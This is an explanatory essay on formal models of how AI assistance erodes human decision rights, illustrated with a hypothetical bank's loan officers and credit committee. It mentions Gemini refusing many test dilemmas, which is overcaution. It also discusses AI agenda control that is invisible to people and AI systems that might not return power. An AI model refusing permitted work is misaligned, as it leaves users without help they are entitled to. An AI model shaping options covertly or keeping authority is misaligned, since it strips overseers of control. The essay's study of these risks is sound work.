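# Formal models of how AI assistance reduces human decision rights in organisations, and how to test them

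## Decision rights, authority and what it means to lose them

When an organisation brings an AI system into its decisions, the people who used to make those decisions can lose some control over them. The organisation may take away their right to decide, or they may keep that right but approve whatever the system produces. Economists, computer scientists and policy researchers have written mathematical models of how control over a class of decisions passes from people to AI systems, or from some people to others. Most of these models date from 2020 to 2026, and much of their vocabulary comes from an older economic theory of the firm, which deals with who in a company should decide what.

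A hypothetical bank helps define the terms. Its loan officers decide on loans of up to €50,000, and for each application an AI system advises them whether to lend and how much. A five-member credit committee decides on larger loans by majority vote. Head office sets the policy, which covers the lending limits, the criteria, and which AI system the branches use and how they use it.

### What a decision right is, and who should hold it

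A decision right is the recognised entitlement to choose among options on behalf of an organisation. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define it as "the right to decide on and to take an action". They add that "right" has no normative content here. Saying that a loan officer holds a decision right describes how the bank works and leaves open whether she ought to hold it.

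In principle, a company's board and chief executive hold all of its decision rights and assign them through job descriptions, committee memberships, budgets and custom. Employees cannot sell the rights they receive, and Jensen and Meckling build much of their theory on that fact. In a market, someone who knows better what to do with an asset can buy it, so the right to decide tends to pass to people with the relevant knowledge without anyone assigning it. A loan officer cannot sell her lending limit to a colleague who understands farming better, so management has to decide who should have it and may choose the wrong person.

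Where a decision right should sit depends on how hard it is to pass on the relevant knowledge. General knowledge, such as a price or a quantity, is easy to pass on, but specific knowledge is hard. A loan applicant's income fits in a database field, while the loan officer's hunch that the applicant's main customer is about to close its local plant may never be recorded, partly because nobody knows in advance that it will matter. An organisation can either pass the knowledge to the person who holds the right or give the right to the person who has the knowledge. Moving a decision down to the branches reduces the cost of poor information but raises agency costs, which arise because employees have their own aims (an officer with a bonus for volume may lend too freely) and because restraining them takes money and effort. The best place for the right is where the sum of these two costs is lowest.

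New information technology can centralise decision rights or disperse them. At Mrs. Fields' Cookies, in Jensen and Meckling's example, detailed store data let headquarters direct the company's shops day by day and even hour by hour. J.C. Penney used closed-circuit television to show goods to its local store managers, and transferred much of the purchasing to them. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect that AI will centralise or disperse decisions, because the effect depends largely on whose knowledge the system makes easier to transfer.

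### The four steps of a decision

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) splits a decision into four steps: proposing a course of action (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring the performance of the people involved and rewarding them accordingly (monitoring). Decision management consists of initiation and implementation, and decision control consists of ratification and monitoring.

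Their hypothesis is that organisations assign the management and control of decisions to different people when those who manage decisions do not bear the financial consequences. A loan officer who lends badly loses the shareholders' money and none of her own, so a committee approves the large loans that officers propose, and head office reviews the small ones afterwards.

### Formal and real authority

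Formal authority is the decision right as written in rules, contracts or job descriptions, while real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) introduced the distinction. Its examples include shareholders with little control over their board, boards swayed by top executives, and executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

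A boss who knows much less than her subordinate, and whose aims do not differ too sharply from his, does better to accept his proposal than to pick an alternative blindly, so she can defer to him without being lazy. An overloaded boss also defers, because she has no time to inform herself about each matter, and she ends up endorsing projects she would have turned down had she understood them. Aghion and Tirole's model concerns human bosses and subordinates, but little in this reasoning requires the subordinate to be a person.

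*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park also considers the vendor's influence. A bank using such a system can rewrite its prompts and workflow but cannot undo the vendor's training that gave the system its leanings, so the vendor may have some control over loans it has no formal authority to approve. Park compared versions of an open model, Meta's Llama, before and after such training, and found that the trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it good reason to. The scenarios were constructed and no real decision was at stake, but they show that someone else can set limits on what a manager's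 instructions achieve.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has had to make the same distinction for actual loans. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores applicants but does not lend, and in the disputed case an employee of the bank took the final decision. The court ruled in December 2023 that the score could itself count as an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, it relied on the referring court's description of what happened in practice, which was that the bank drew "strongly" on the score and that an insufficient one led to refusal "in almost all cases". The employee therefore had the formal authority, but SCHUFA had most of the real authority over applicants with low scores. The description does not cover applicants with good scores, and the employee may have turned many of them down. The classification matters because European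 law entitles people subject to an automated decision to meaningful information about the logic behind it.

### Three ways to use AI

Engineers have long graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote undersea work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Three levels are usually enough to identify who decides: the AI advises and a person decides and acts, the AI acts after a person approves, or the AI acts alone while people at most observe.

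For a loan, the four steps then fall out as follows.

| Use of AI | Proposing | Approving | Carrying out | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | AI, alongside the officer | Officer or committee | Officer | People |
| Acts after approval | AI | Officer or committee | AI | People |
| Acts alone | AI | AI | AI | People, if anyone |

An AI that acts only after approval fits Fama and Jensen's scheme fairly well, since the system manages the decision and a person controls it. An AI that acts alone does not fit, because the same system carries out every step, such as proposing, approving and paying out a loan. Fama and Jensen describe small firms that safely leave every step with one person, because that person owns the business and bears the losses from her own mistakes. An AI system owns nothing and bears no losses, so any protection for shareholders must come from monitoring.

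Real arrangements are less tidy than the table. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*'s summary of Feng and colleagues' scale, at the approver level the agent asks for approval only in specified risk scenarios and otherwise goes ahead without it. A bank that sends only unusual-looking applications to an officer has therefore moved the approval of ordinary ones to the AI, however the bank labels the arrangement in its process chart.

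Feng and colleagues stress that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. The bank could buy a very capable system and let it only advise. Companies seem to choose the level case by case. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and sorts decisions by how ambiguous they are and how serious an error would be. At One New Zealand, a telecommunications company, AI agents resolve more than 60 percent of customer questions in its app, but an agent only makes recommendations about power use in the network, and people decide. Marketing staff there review the audiences that an agent selects before they launch a campaign, and may give the agent more autonomy as their confidence grows. These are executives'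 accounts, and their staff might describe things differently. But the marketing example shows an ordinary way for an agent to go from acting after approval to acting alone, without anyone explicitly deciding to give up the right to approve.

### Three kinds of loss

Erosion is a lasting fall in people's formal or real authority over a class of decisions. It takes three forms, which call for different remedies.

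The number of people who hold a decision right may fall. Suppose head office rules that the AI will approve loans under €10,000 by itself. Loan officers immediately lose their formal authority over those loans, and the rulebook shows the change. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study from the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) call this human disenfranchisement. They propose to track it, along with other changes that have the same effect, by counting the groups whose agreement can settle a decision.

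People may also hold a decision right without using it. A loan officer who approves every recommendation after a glance still has the same lending limit under the same rules, and she could start reading the files at any time.

People may also keep a decision right but lose the skill or information to use it. Perhaps the officer has not assessed a business plan in four years, or her screen shows the AI's recommendation but not the accounts behind it. She can still refuse, but she has no grounds for doing so. She needs training or data, so telling her to check harder will not help.

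In the bank's files, an officer who does not check looks much like one who cannot, since both approve nearly everything. Removing the AI for a month will show the difference. An officer who had merely stopped checking will be slow at first and then decide about as well as she used to, while one who cannot check will not get back to her earlier standard.

The most common figure in such files is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that the responsible person changes or rejects. An officer who receives 200 recommendations in a month, changes six and rejects four has an override rate of 5 percent. The rate alone is little evidence of how well she reviewed them. Suppose ten of the 200 were wrong. An officer who read everything closely and overrode exactly those ten would have a rate of 5 percent, but so would one who overrode ten at random to look diligent, and she would catch only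 half an error on average. A rate near zero can mean that the system is excellent or that the officer doesn't read its recommendations. The rate also covers only recommendations that reach a person, so it excludes loans that the AI approves alone and any applications that the system screened out beforehand.

### When delegation becomes erosion

Delegation that an organisation can withdraw at will is not yet erosion. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) take the strictest view of this in *Informal Authority in Organizations*. They argue that because a boss is free to reverse whatever her subordinates decide, none of them has any formal authority. Subordinates decide under an informal promise that lasts only while both sides find it worth keeping. On that view, the loan officer never had formal authority to lose, and an AI system with a lending limit has none either. Defining a decision right as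 a recognised entitlement is looser and better suited to lending limits that stand for years, but revocability still matters under that definition. If head office can take the limit back from the AI and have officers deciding competently the next day, it has lost none of its authority.

The bank can revoke a delegation "at will" only if it still has enough officers who can judge a loan and the information they need to do it. Moon and Boudreaux report that several theories propose a threshold beyond which the skills and institutions needed to take decisions back may no longer exist, and they recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. A delegation that is revocable on paper can therefore turn into erosion without any change to the rules.

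It also matters who can withdraw the AI's authority. Only head office can take back the AI's lending limit, so an arrangement that head office rightly regards as revocable may be a lasting loss for the loan officer. A claim that AI has eroded authority is incomplete unless it specifies whose authority and over which class of decisions.

The erosion of loan officers' decision rights need not be harmful. If decisions on small loans depend almost entirely on income and repayment history, officers have little specific knowledge to add. If they also favour people they know, moving the right away from them reduces both of the costs that Jensen and Meckling weigh against each other. The economic theory gives no reason to preserve the officers' say for its own sake. Losing it may still do harm if local knowledge stops reaching the decision, if officers have to answer for loans they do not control,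 which Park describes as accountability separating from control, or if the bank has no human judges of credit left to fall back on when the system starts to fail.

### What a formal model is for

The claim that "AI is weakening the officers' authority" fits almost any set of loan files. A formal model replaces it with quantities and rules that connect them, so readers can see the modeller's assumptions and work out what they predict. If a prediction fails, some part of the model is wrong.

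Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, offers a compact example. The degree of authority that an organisation gives to its AI is a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

executed recommendation = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference recommendation comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently of the AI. In the bank example, this is the officer's own assessment. If the AI recommends a loan of €20,000, the officer's assessment is €40,000, and head office has set α, the weight on the AI's recommendation, at 0.75, then the bank lends €25,000.

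The model assumes that the decision is an amount and that the officer reaches her figure independently. A choice between lending and refusing has no intermediate values, so the weight would need another interpretation there, such as the share of disagreements in which the AI's answer stands.

The equation also implies that if the AI's figure rises by €1,000 and the officer's assessment stays the same, the loan should rise by €750. If the bank's records show that it rises by the full €1,000, α is 1 in practice, whatever its value in the policy document.

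The main concern is the independence assumption. Dixon wants the organisation to be able to revert to the reference process whenever the AI looks unreliable, which means setting α to 0 in the equation. But suppose the officer habitually looks at the AI's figure first, sees €20,000, and writes down €21,000 as her own view. If head office sets α to 0, the bank will lend €21,000, an amount the AI has still influenced.

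## Voting models: counting the groups that can settle a decision

Dixon's equation describes one officer and one AI system, but the bank's credit committee has five voting members, and each member's control over a loan depends on whose support she needs. Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint choice, to model such decisions and count the groups that can settle them.

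The model reflects a broader worry, set out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI seizing power. People steer all three deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because all three need their work. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit gives the example of governments, which need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army. He thinks governments are less likely to be democratic once they no longer need this.

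Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become "effectively irreversible". Their argument has no formal model and concerns whole societies, so a bank can't use it to measure how far the process has gone within its own organisation. Moon and Boudreaux try to provide a way to measure this.

### Decisive coalitions on the credit committee

A coalition is decisive if its agreement settles a decision whatever everyone else wants. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines a coalition as decisive for option x over option y if the whole group ranks x above y whenever all the coalition's members do. A coalition that is decisive for every pair of options is simply called decisive. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves.

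The committee has five members, A, B, C, D and E. Under majority rule, any three of them can approve or refuse a loan, so sixteen coalitions are decisive: ten with three members, five with four, and the full committee. Only the ten groups of three are minimal, because any larger group can lose a member and still decide the loan.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. On the present committee, every minimal coalition consists of three humans. The distribution is even, with each member belonging to six of the ten minimal coalitions.

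### Removing people and admitting AI

The first of Moon and Boudreaux's three mechanisms, human disenfranchisement, leaves fewer people in deciding roles. Suppose head office cuts the committee from five members to three. Two votes now make a majority, so there are three minimal coalitions of two people each. Their composition is still entirely human, but their size has fallen from three to two.

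Under the second mechanism, AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and change the make-up of the deciding groups. Suppose AI systems take over the seats of D and E. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one of them, A with B and C, is all human. Six combine two humans with one AI, and three combine one human with both AIs. The same arithmetic gives the other cases:

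| AI members out of five | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The minimal coalitions have three members in every row. A bank that tracked only their size would notice the cut from five members to three but miss a complete takeover by AI. A bank that tracked only their composition would notice the takeover but miss the cut.

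The number of all-human coalitions also falls faster than the number of humans. After one replacement, the committee is still 80 percent human but has lost six of the ten coalitions that could settle a loan without an AI. The next replacement removes three of the remaining four. Moon and Boudreaux propose their metrics partly to detect nonlinear acceleration, which appears even in this small committee.

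They also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as military applications and critical infrastructure. With two AIs on the committee, each minimal coalition contains at least one human, so a rule requiring one human in every coalition would be met. Yet both AIs and one human can outvote the other two humans. If the bank instead requires four votes out of five, there are five minimal coalitions, each with at least two humans, but none is all human. The three humans can then block any loan but cannot approve one unless an AI agrees. A minimum for human presence should therefore state whether people must be able to settle a decision by themselves or only to block one.

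### AI members that vote alike

The table treats each AI as a separate voter. If both AIs run on the same model and read the same loan file, they may always vote the same way. The committee then has four voters in effect: a pair with two votes, and three humans with one vote each. Three votes still win, which leaves four minimal coalitions. Three of them consist of the pair and one human, and the fourth consists of all three humans.

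The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, shows how much the pair gains. A member holds a critical position in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without her. Her power is her share of all the critical positions, counted across every winning coalition. On the all-human committee, each member holds six of the thirty critical positions, and so has one fifth of the power.

With the pair in place, eight coalitions win. The pair is critical in the six where one or two humans join it. Each human is critical in two, the one where she alone joins the pair and the one where all three humans win without the pair. The pair therefore holds six of the twelve critical positions, which gives it half the voting power with two fifths of the votes. Each human's share of the power falls from one fifth to one sixth.

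If every member votes by tossing a coin, the same counts give the probability that changing one member's vote would change the outcome. For each human, this probability was 37.5 percent on the old committee and is now 25 percent. For the pair, it is 75 percent. A common objection to the index is that real members do not vote at random. If A, B and C nearly always agree about loans, they win nearly every vote and the pair rarely matters, whatever its share of the index.

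### Controlling the order of the votes

An AI system can influence a committee's decisions without being a member, by shaping which alternatives reach the people who decide. This is AI agenda control, the third of Moon and Boudreaux's three mechanisms. Boudreaux describes it as the most subtle of the three in an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). Political scientists and economists studied agenda control long before AI, and two of their standard models show how it works.

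Suppose a hotel owner wants a large loan, and the committee of five humans can grant all of it, grant half, or refuse. A and B think a half-built hotel would be the worst result. C likes the project. D and E are cautious and would risk only half.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Refuse | Full loan | Half loan |
| C | Full loan | Half loan | Refuse |
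| D and E | Half loan | Refuse | Full loan |

The full loan beats the half loan by three votes to two, and the half loan beats refusal by the same margin, but refusal beats the full loan by four votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each member's own ranking is consistent.

If an AI system acts as the committee's secretary and decides the order of the votes, it can produce any of the three results without casting a vote. The winner of the first vote faces the remaining option in the second. If the first vote is between the half loan and refusal, the half loan wins and then loses to the full loan. If it is between refusal and the full loan, refusal wins and then loses to the half loan. If it is between the full loan and the half loan, the full loan wins and then loses to refusal.

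This assumes that members vote for whatever they prefer in each round. Members who think ahead would vote differently, but for each of the three results there is still an order that produces it. In the first order, the half loan is put against refusal. Members know that the half loan would then lose to the full loan, while refusal would beat the full loan. They are therefore choosing between the full loan and refusal, and refusal wins by four to one. A secretary who wants the full loan must now put refusal against the full loan first and keep the half loan for the end.

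Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, prove a more general result for voters who think ahead. Their agenda setter makes a series of proposals, fitting each to the policy left by earlier votes. Although she cannot commit in advance to later proposals, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial policy. The result depends on a condition on preferences that holds when there is a rich range of options, as in dividing a sum of money.

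Some evidence also comes from real decisions. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, applied their theory to a large flying club they belonged to, when its members met to vote on how many aircraft to keep and which kinds. They concluded that controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision within a range of circumstances, but they did not yet know the limits of that range.

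### Take it or leave it

The second model, which does not require a circle, comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). One person makes a single proposal, which the voters can accept or reject but not amend. If they reject it, the status quo stands, and the proposer does not control what the status quo is.

Suppose head office asks the committee to set a loss limit for farm loans, which is the share that may go bad in a year before the bank stops new lending. The limit is now 2 percent. The five members' ideal limits are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 percent, and each member prefers whichever limit is closer to her ideal. C, the median member, wants 5 percent. For her, 2 percent is three points too low, so she will accept any proposal up to 8 percent, which is three points too high. D and E want a looser limit than C and will vote with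 her.

If the AI that drafts the proposal favours a limit of 7 percent, it gets 7. If it favours 10, it can get 8, or slightly less to secure C's vote. In both cases the committee adopts a limit well above the 5 percent that would have beaten every alternative in a head-to-head vote.

The proposer has more room when the status quo is further from C's preferred 5 percent. With a status quo of 4 percent, C would accept nothing above 6. With a status quo of 5 percent, she would accept no change, and because the options lie on a single scale, a series of proposals could not get around her. The committee could also protect itself by allowing amendments, since any member could then propose 5 percent. When an AI drafts policy papers, the bank should therefore check whether members can propose alternatives and have enough information to write them.

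None of this changes the voting rule, so a count based on the rule alone still gives ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. Capturing agenda control requires applying the definition of decisiveness to each pair of options separately. Suppose only the AI can propose a new limit. Each minimal coalition for moving from 2 to 5 percent then consists of the AI and any three members. The AI alone can keep the limit at 2 percent by making no proposal.

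The analyst therefore has to count over options that nobody put forward, and may not know what they were. Boudreaux similarly calls the mechanism "practically invisible" to the people affected, who would not know about the options an AI leaves out.

### Options an AI will not recommend

Head office can find out who drafts the proposals, but the limits that a vendor's training imposes are harder to see. Park's behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that a trained system can realistically produce in a given situation. If granting the hotel loan is outside that set, the committee may never read a good case for it, even though nobody at the bank decided to exclude that option.

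Park defines the set with probabilities, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Let p be the probability that it recommends option B when the question is worded neutrally. Instructions and context can change that probability, but only within a "deviation budget", which Park measures by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a choice between two options, a model that starts out favouring B can switch to favouring A only if its budget is at least

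d = −½ ln(4p(1 − p)).

A strong initial leaning is much harder to reverse than a moderate one. The required budget is about 0.51 if the model recommends B 90 percent of the time, 1.61 at 99 percent, and 2.76 at 99.9 percent.

Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must either continue production and monitor the level (option A) or halt production and look for the source (option B). In every dilemma, option B was the one that fitted the vendors' published values. Park put each dilemma to each model 50 times in neutral wording, and 50 times under each of three pressures towards option A: shareholders' interests, an imminent financial crisis, and competition. A reversal occurred when a model favoured B in neutral wording but chose A in most of the 50 runs under one of the pressures.

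| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured B at the start | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before the vendor's further training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after it | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two Llama rows give the clearest evidence, because the models have the same architecture and received the same prompts. Training made reversals rarer and made the model start on the B side far more often. The commercial models differed mostly in dilemmas about harm to third parties, where GPT-5 mini reversed in 78 percent of cases and Claude in 11 percent. Neither reversed at all on physical safety or honesty. Park also considered Google's Gemini but left it out of the main analysis because it refused to answer many of the dilemmas.

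In a second study, the two Llama versions ranked five groups by priority in decisions such as cutting costs or moving a plant. Shareholders came first in 69 percent of the answers before the training and 28 percent after it, while customers rose from 8 to 42 percent. The rankings stayed about as lopsided as before, so the training had changed which groups the model favoured without making it more balanced.

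These results are good evidence that vendors' training limits what a model will recommend, but weaker evidence about lost authority. A careful company would want some of this rigidity, since a single sentence about bankruptcy is a poor reason to keep selling food with rising contamination. The models are small, and a bank's real loan file would contain far more context than Park's prompts. Nobody can observe the deviation budget directly. Park found that the trained Llama reversed less often where the formula gives a higher threshold, but the comparison uses only 19 dilemmas, and almost any theory would predict that a model close to an even split reverses more easily. No manager read the recommendations, so the study cannot show whether people would have followed them.

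GPT-5 mini and Claude come from different vendors, but each chose option B in all 1,000 of its neutral runs. A bank that gave committee seats to these two rival products would have two members that always vote together on questions like these. But Park wrote the dilemmas to pit vendors' values against other aims, and the models may disagree much more on ordinary credit decisions.

### The end state

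Moon and Boudreaux derive a formal end state of this process in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Two well-known results in social choice theory are similar and help explain what such a coalition would be.

The first is Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that turn the members' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. Arrow required the group's ranking to be consistent, so if x ranks above y and y above z, x must rank above z. If every member prefers x to y, the group must rank x above y. The group's ranking of x and y may depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that any rule that meets these conditions makes one member a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

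The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* uses decisive coalitions. It first shows that a coalition that is decisive for one pair of options is decisive for all pairs. The next step implies that the members shared by two decisive coalitions are also decisive. In the hotel loan example, suppose that A, B and C form one decisive coalition and C, D and E form another. A, B and C prefer the full loan to the half loan, so the group must too. C, D and E prefer the half loan to refusal, so the group must too. To be consistent, the group must then prefer the full loan to refusal. But C is the only member who does, so she has prevailed over the other four. By the independence condition, she will prevail whenever the members divide this way over those two options, and by the first step she is decisive for every other pair too. In any finite group, repeating this kind of step eventually leaves one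 person who is decisive alone.

The real committee has no dictator because majority rule does not guarantee a consistent ranking. It can produce circles, as it did with the hotel, and these circles give the secretary its power over the outcome.

The second result, from Gibbard's *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), relaxes the demand for consistency but keeps Arrow's other conditions. The group's indifference no longer has to carry over from one pair of options to the next. A committee may be indifferent between lending €100,000 and €101,000, and between €101,000 and €102,000, but still care about the difference between €100,000 and €150,000. Gibbard proves that such a rule produces an oligarchy, a particular set of people who decide any issue on which they all agree. If they disagree, the group is indifferent.

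An oligarchy is a single minimal decisive coalition, much like Moon and Boudreaux's end state, and a dictator is an oligarchy with one member. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) notes that much of the later research on Arrow's theorem finds a similar structure after weakening the consistency requirement. In this structure, the overlap between decisive coalitions is also decisive, and each member of the deciding group can block a strict collective preference.

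The credit committee would reach this state if three AIs sat on it and always voted alike. They would form a majority by themselves, so A and B could neither approve nor stop a loan. Only the committee would have reached the end state, since the loan officers and head office would still decide other matters.

People can still have control when only one minimal coalition remains. If the five original members had to agree unanimously on every loan, the only minimal coalition would be all five of them. This fits the formal description of the end state, yet each person has a veto. Using the end state as a warning therefore requires checking who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

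When members of an oligarchy disagree, the group may be indifferent in Gibbard's sense, but the bank must still either pay out the loan or not, so something has to break the tie. Park suggests that organisations may hand contested decisions to AI for this reason, since a system that rules out some options in advance spares them an internal dispute. This is still a conjecture, but if it is right, AI would gain influence first over the questions that divide people most.

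### Whether the end state is irreversible

Moon and Boudreaux link the end state to irreversibility and recommend measuring how far an organisation is from that state. The theorems of Arrow and Gibbard do not establish that link. They describe what any rule with certain properties must look like, but not how one rule turns into another over time or what would prevent a change back. If head office replaces three people on the committee with AIs on Monday and restores them on Tuesday, the number of all-human coalitions goes from ten to zero and back to ten.

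In the interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to go back. The AIs would be in control and might decide not to return power. People might have lost the necessary skills. Removing AI from many decision-making structures at once would be costly and complex. All three are plausible, but they are claims about how AI systems, people and organisations behave, and they need evidence of their own.

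The first reason comes closest to following from the mathematics. If the coalition is decisive for literally all choices, it also decides who sits on the committee and how the committee votes, so nobody can change either without the coalition's consent. This argument requires the coalition to be decisive for every choice. No group inside a bank is, because shareholders can replace the bank's management and a regulator can withdraw its licence. Even a coalition that controlled its own membership might agree to give up that control, and whether an AI would do so depends on how it was trained.

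Lost skill and the cost of removing the AI can make a change permanent long before the end state. Suppose all ten minimal coalitions are still human, but none of the committee's five members has judged a loan unaided for years. The metrics would show no loss, although the committee could not manage without its AI. A bank that lets one AI decide everything for a month has reached the end state, but it can leave that state if it has kept its trained staff and their records. Distance from the end state is therefore an unreliable guide to how easily people could take back their decisions.

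### What the counts leave out

To count decisive coalitions, an analyst must specify who the members are and which of them are AI. This is easy when an AI holds a seat, but much harder when five people vote and several of them consult the same AI system. Suppose A, B and C always adopt its recommendation. The formal count would show ten all-human coalitions and no AI on the committee, even though the system settles every loan. The three AIs that vote alike would have no more control than it does. The metrics can reflect real authority only if the analyst finds out how the members reach their votes.

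The warning signs that Boudreaux lists in the interview would help here. He would look at how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI has authority over. He and his colleagues are also developing agency audits that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Such an audit would have to cover the setting as well as the model, because the same system would have very different effects on who decides if one bank gave it a seat on its committee and another used it to check spelling.

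It also matters whom an AI member answers to. The count treats AI as a category of voter, but if head office writes the instructions for both AIs on the committee, their half of the voting power belongs largely to head office. Authority has then moved from the humans on the committee to other humans. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) brings this out by applying social choice theory to the AI system as the voting rule instead of as a voter, and examining how well its decisions respond to people's preferences.

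Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework that would give the people affected a say at many points in a system's development, including whether to build it, which data to use and what to optimise. At the bank, officers and borrowers could help decide how to weigh a missed payment against a long record of repayment in the lending criteria. If people can set and revise the rules that the two AI members follow, they may have more control than we would infer from one all-human coalition in ten. Bachmann and colleagues do not test the framework in an organisation.

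The count also ignores the quality and importance of decisions. An AI member affects the count in the same way whether it catches bad loans or approves them, and a vote on office furniture counts as much as one on a loan that could ruin the bank. To add up its results across decisions, an organisation would have to choose weights, which social choice theory does not supply.

Finally, the model leaves out incentives and only combines the members' preferences by a rule. It doesn't explain why head office would give an AI a seat, whether an officer would still look for good borrowers if an AI could overrule her, or why a member would bother to read a loan file when her vote rarely changes the result. A member who stops reading keeps her vote and her one fifth of the Banzhaf power.

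## Incentive models: a worker's authority when AI informs the boss

Aghion and Tirole's model includes the incentives that the voting models leave out. In it, a worker must make an effort to find out which course of action is best, and his boss can overrule him. If an AI system keeps the boss better informed, the worker has less reason to make that effort. He can lose most of his real authority this way, even though the AI makes no decisions and the formal rules stay the same.

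### Effort and the chance of being overruled

Suppose a bank's head office asks a local loan officer to suggest one new lending scheme for a town. At first, neither side can tell the many possible schemes apart. The best one for the bank earns it a profit of B. The officer's favourite, which might help her career or create little paperwork, is worth b to her. The bank expects to earn αB if it launches her favourite, and she expects a benefit of βb if it launches its own. Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1, and higher values mean that the two sides' interests agree more closely. (This α is unrelated to the weight in Dixon's equation.) Launching nothing is worth zero to both, and some schemes are bad enough that neither side would pick one at random.

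The two sides investigate separately. With probability E, head office learns what every scheme would yield; otherwise it learns nothing. The officer learns the same with probability e, but the effort brings the officer a disutility g(e) that rises more and more steeply with e.

Head office has the formal authority. If it is informed, it launches its own favourite whatever the officer suggests. If only she is informed, it approves her suggestion, because αB is better than nothing. If neither side is informed, the bank launches no scheme. The expected payoffs are therefore

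head office: EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of its own effort

officer: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The officer's effort pays off only when head office is uninformed. She works up to the point where a little more effort would cost her as much as it brings in, which gives the first-order condition

(1 − E)b = g′(e),

where g′(e) is the marginal cost of effort. A better-informed head office makes the left side smaller, so she works less.

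Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, such as those of tax evasion and embezzlement. In monitoring models, everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, and closer checking makes people behave better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows the right answer until someone looks for it. The effect of head office's AI on officers therefore depends on what the AI is for. Software that detects forged income statements should make officers more careful, while software that finds promising lending schemes gives them less reason to look for any.

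### A worked case

In the original model, head office spends its own time and effort gathering information. An AI can supply information with little extra time or effort, so E depends mainly on how good the system is. Aghion and Tirole briefly consider a boss whose E is fixed in a similar way, by public information or long experience. They conclude that she should keep authority over matters she knows very well.

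Suppose the officer's private benefit b is 1 and her cost of effort is e²/2; these values illustrate the model and are not published estimates. Her marginal cost is then e, so she chooses e = 1 − E, and her effort falls as E rises. She has real authority when she is informed and head office is not. The probability of this is (1 − E)e, or (1 − E)², which also falls as E rises.

| Chance that head office is informed (E) | Officer's effort (e) | Officer's real authority | Chance that neither is informed |
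|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

If the AI raises E from 0.3 to 0.7, the officer's real authority falls from 0.49 to 0.09, with no change in her formal authority. If she had kept working as hard as before, it would have fallen only to 0.21. The rest of the drop occurs because she chooses to put in less effort.

Head office is informed more than twice as often, yet the last column shows that the chance that nobody has found a scheme worth launching is still 21 percent. The bank gains anyway, because it gets its own favourite scheme more often. Another cost function would give different figures, but the officer's effort would still fall as E rises.

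The bank's records may not show the change. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule workers as one way to measure real authority, but warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship. An officer may never propose the option she prefers if she expects head office to reject it, so the number of overruled proposals can fall even as she loses her authority.

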